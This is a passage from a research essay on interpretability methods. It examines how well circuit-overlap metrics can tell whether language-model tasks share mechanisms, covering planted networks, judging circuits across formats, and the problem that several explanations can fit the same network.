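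The planted networks should also vary the answers independently of the mechanism. The similarity controls compare prompts, but the neurons come from the position just before the answer, where neurons that favour a type of answer could matter most. This is a serious possibility because Csordás and colleagues found that sharing follows inputs and outputs.

### A trunk shared by judging tasks

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, and the grade can change with the requested format. The same model may rate two sentences as fairly similar on a scale of 1 to 5 but answer "No" when asked whether they are similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this inconsistency to a shared judging mechanism followed by separate output stages.

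One study traced circuits in five models for five judging tasks, including grammaticality, entailment, sentence similarity and preference between responses. Its method extends edge attribution patching to connections between token positions. For circuits made of the top 200 edges in Gemma-3-12B, the intersection over union (IoU) of components was 61% for grammaticality and entailment, 62% for entailment and similarity, and 49% for grammaticality and preference.

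Unlike the other two studies, this one measures how consistent a task's circuit is across different samples of the task's data. Feldhus and colleagues split each task's data into random halves, found a circuit on each half, and compared the two circuits' top 100 edges. Over ten splits, the average edge IoU ranged from 22% to 78% depending on the model and task, with chance below 7%.

The baseline can differ greatly between tasks in one model. In Gemma-3-12B, agreement between the two halves was 77% for sentence similarity but 35% for grammaticality. A 30% overlap with another task's circuit would therefore be close to the baseline for grammaticality but far below it for sentence similarity.

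Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether the trunk is specific to judging. They zeroed the components shared by the rating and yes-or-no circuits, then measured performance on knowledge questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%. Removing the same number of random components lowered it to 20%, so they describe the judging mechanism in this model as modular.

But the clinical questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The random ablation had already destroyed the model's ability to answer, so no other ablation could do noticeably worse. The same is true of every knowledge test they ran on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their criterion for entanglement required removing the trunk to do more harm than removing random components, which was practically impossible in these two models. In Gemma-3-12B, the random ablation left clinical accuracy at 56% while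 removing the trunk lowered it to 18%, and the researchers did report entanglement there.

The best evidence for a shared trunk is an interchange intervention between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the trunk's activity during a five-star rating and inserted it into a yes-or-no prompt whose answer should have been negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict to positive in at least 99% of cases for entailment, similarity and preference. In the other four models, it changed at most 4.2% of entailment verdicts.

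They attribute the failures mainly to output stages that do not accept the inserted pattern, but acknowledge that the pattern itself might be specific to one format. Two planted networks could test this explanation, one with a shared judge and a selective output stage, and the other with a separate judge for each format. If the insertion failed equally often in both, a failure would not be evidence for either arrangement.

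### Conditions that planted benchmarks leave untested

Even a metric that passed all these tests would face conditions in large models that current planted networks lack or include only in simple forms:

- *Scale.* A cutoff of 0.1% selects 2,523 neurons in the largest model that Han and colleagues tested, but only one in a planted network with 1,000 neurons. A threshold that works on the small network may therefore give the wrong verdict on the large one.
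- *Dense superposition.* In networks with hand-written superposition, few circuits are active at once. If many more were active, the collateral damage from an ablation could make separate mechanisms look shared.
- *Redundancy.* In Gemma-3-27B, circuits from two halves of the entailment data had an edge IoU of only 31%, compared with 65% in the 12-billion-parameter version. Feldhus and colleagues think the larger model has several equivalent pathways. Noisier attribution scores could also explain the drop, and planted backups are so far too simple to show which explanation is right.
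- *Partial sharing.* Most validations compare fully shared with fully separate mechanisms. As the parser example shows, a metric can handle both extremes and still miss one shared step between private ones.
- *Input-dependent sharing.* A model might recall 7 × 8 as a fact but calculate 47 × 38. Arithmetic would then share a mechanism with factual recall on some inputs only. An average over all inputs would give an intermediate score, which looks the same as partial sharing on every input.
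- *Roles without a crisp definition.* A planted role has a token that switches it on, whereas "social reasoning" depends on which tasks researchers put under that name. Han and colleagues based their domains on brain networks, but note that nobody has directly tested many of the tasks against brain responses. Assigning some tasks to another domain could change the measured separation.
- *Mechanisms that match no human-written program.* Kisako and colleagues suggest that language models may do arithmetic with memorised results or a collection of heuristics. Two roles could share half of these heuristics without sharing any step that a programmer would have named.

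Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. An experimenter could already build a network with a shared step between private ones, or with a role that uses a shared mechanism on half its inputs. Nobody can specify the correct answer in advance for a mechanism that no human has thought of, but gradient descent may produce such a mechanism inside a module whose wiring forces two roles to share it.

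### When several explanations are correct

A planted answer may also not be the only correct one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network under causal tests, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

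Whether two roles are judged to share a mechanism can depend on which valid explanation a researcher picks. For example, suppose three units in a network, h₁, h₂ and h₃, all hold x. Role P outputs the sign of h₁ + h₂, and role Q outputs the sign of h₂ + h₃. For each role, either of its two units is enough when the other is zero.

| Circuit chosen for P | Circuit chosen for Q | IoU |
|---|---|---|
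| Unit 1 | Unit 3 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | Unit 2 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | Units 2 and 3 | 1/3 |

All six circuits in the table reproduce their role's behaviour perfectly, so a sufficiency test cannot distinguish between them. If the answer key lists only unit 2 for both roles, a discovery method that returns units 1 and 3 will score lower, although those circuits are equally valid.

One reply is to define sharing by the effects of interventions instead of by a chosen circuit. Replacing unit 1 with −x makes only P fail, replacing unit 3 makes only Q fail, and replacing unit 2 makes both fail. These results are the same whichever explanation the researcher prefers, and they correctly describe partial sharing. An answer key for planted networks could record such effects alongside the program. But researchers still have to choose which interventions to include, and Méloux and colleagues found several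 algorithms that all passed causal tests.

A second reply is that stricter or more varied tests would rule out many candidates. Méloux and colleagues themselves refer to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Feldhus and colleagues cite the identifiability problem and follow this approach by restoring edges, steering the model along a single direction and transferring activity between formats. But they applied the later tests to components that edge attribution had already selected. These tests show that those components can carry the judgement, but not whether a different set would also have passed.

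Tiny networks may also exaggerate the problem. A language model has to handle a vast range of inputs with the same weights, which might exclude explanations that work on only a few inputs. But the number of valid explanations could just as well grow with size, because a larger network has many more candidate circuits, and nobody can list them all to check.

For many practical purposes, a description of a model's mechanisms doesn't need to be unique. An engineer who wants to edit a model's arithmetic without harming its grammar needs to predict what the edit will do, and two descriptions that make the same correct prediction are equally useful. A claim that the model *has* a separate arithmetic module needs more support, because it implies that this description is better than the alternatives.

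### Partial bridges to ordinary models

Researchers can at least check whether a result is stable. Han and colleagues found similar patterns of overlap across their six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, so a fluke in one model is unlikely. However, using the same tasks and attribution method could have produced the same error in all six. Retraining one model with different random seeds would test more cleanly how much the pattern depends on chance, but this is expensive for models of this size.

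Agreement between methods is more informative when the methods work differently. Feldhus and colleagues compared their method with a variant that differs only in how it computes gradients, and with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. On ten pairs of entailment prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the two gradient methods had an edge IoU of 0.31 with each other, but each had only 0.03 with ACDC. An IoU of 0.03 is well above chance but far too low to confirm which edges belong to the mechanism, and ten pairs is a very small sample.

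Rewording the prompts gives another within-task baseline. In the same study, rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as using a different half of the data. Renaming labels such as "Sentence:" to "Input:" and rephrasing the question lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. A difference of that size between two roles could therefore come from the prompt template alone.

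A more ambitious approach is to plant a known mechanism inside a model that has already learned from ordinary text. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) distils algorithms written in RASP into a pretrained language model. It reports success with three algorithms, and the variables of each program can be decoded from a subspace of the residual stream. To test a separation metric, an experimenter could inject one algorithm for two roles to share, or a separate copy for each. The surrounding network would then have the superposition and unrelated activity of an ordinary trained model. However, the model may already have its own way of doing the task, or may learn a second one during the injection. Decoding the variables does not rule this out, so the experimenter would have to intervene on the subspace and confirm that both roles depend on it as planned.

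In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from dense models with a similar loss, and some were small enough for people to follow each step.

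A pair of tasks in such a sparse model would make a good intermediate test, because the mechanisms are learned but a person can inspect them. The reference circuit would come from pruning rather than being planted, so it could inherit the errors of ablation. Sparsity also removes much of the superposition that makes ordinary models difficult to analyze. Gao and colleagues found that sparsity reduces capability, and that keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. The models in the three 2026 studies have billions of weights.

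### A minimum standard or a misleading one?

The case for requiring planted tests is that a large model only adds difficulties. If a metric cannot distinguish one parser from two when every other part of the network is known and simple, there is little reason to trust it on a model with billions of weights. Lindner and colleagues express this view when they describe compiled models as a minimum bar.

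A metric could fail on planted networks and still work well on a language model, because planted networks have difficulties of their own, such as the missing lookup entries in compiled networks and the tiny gradients in SIIT networks. Worse, if researchers keep whichever metric scores highest on planted networks, they may select one that scores well because those networks are tidy.

Which view is right depends on why the metric failed. In a network of any size, CKA ignores rotation, and an edge that ends at a component private to one role cannot belong to both roles' circuits. Failures like these are a good reason to reject a metric for the question at hand. A failure caused by missing lookup entries or tiny gradients is instead a reason to repeat the test on a network planted in another way.

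Success on planted networks is weaker evidence about ordinary trained models than this kind of failure. If one metric performs slightly better than another on compiled networks, that is only weak evidence that it will do so on a language model. The evidence would be stronger if the same metric also performed better on networks whose mechanisms were planted in other ways, including pretrained models with injected algorithms. Until somebody runs that comparison, planted tests are more useful for eliminating metrics than for ranking the rest.
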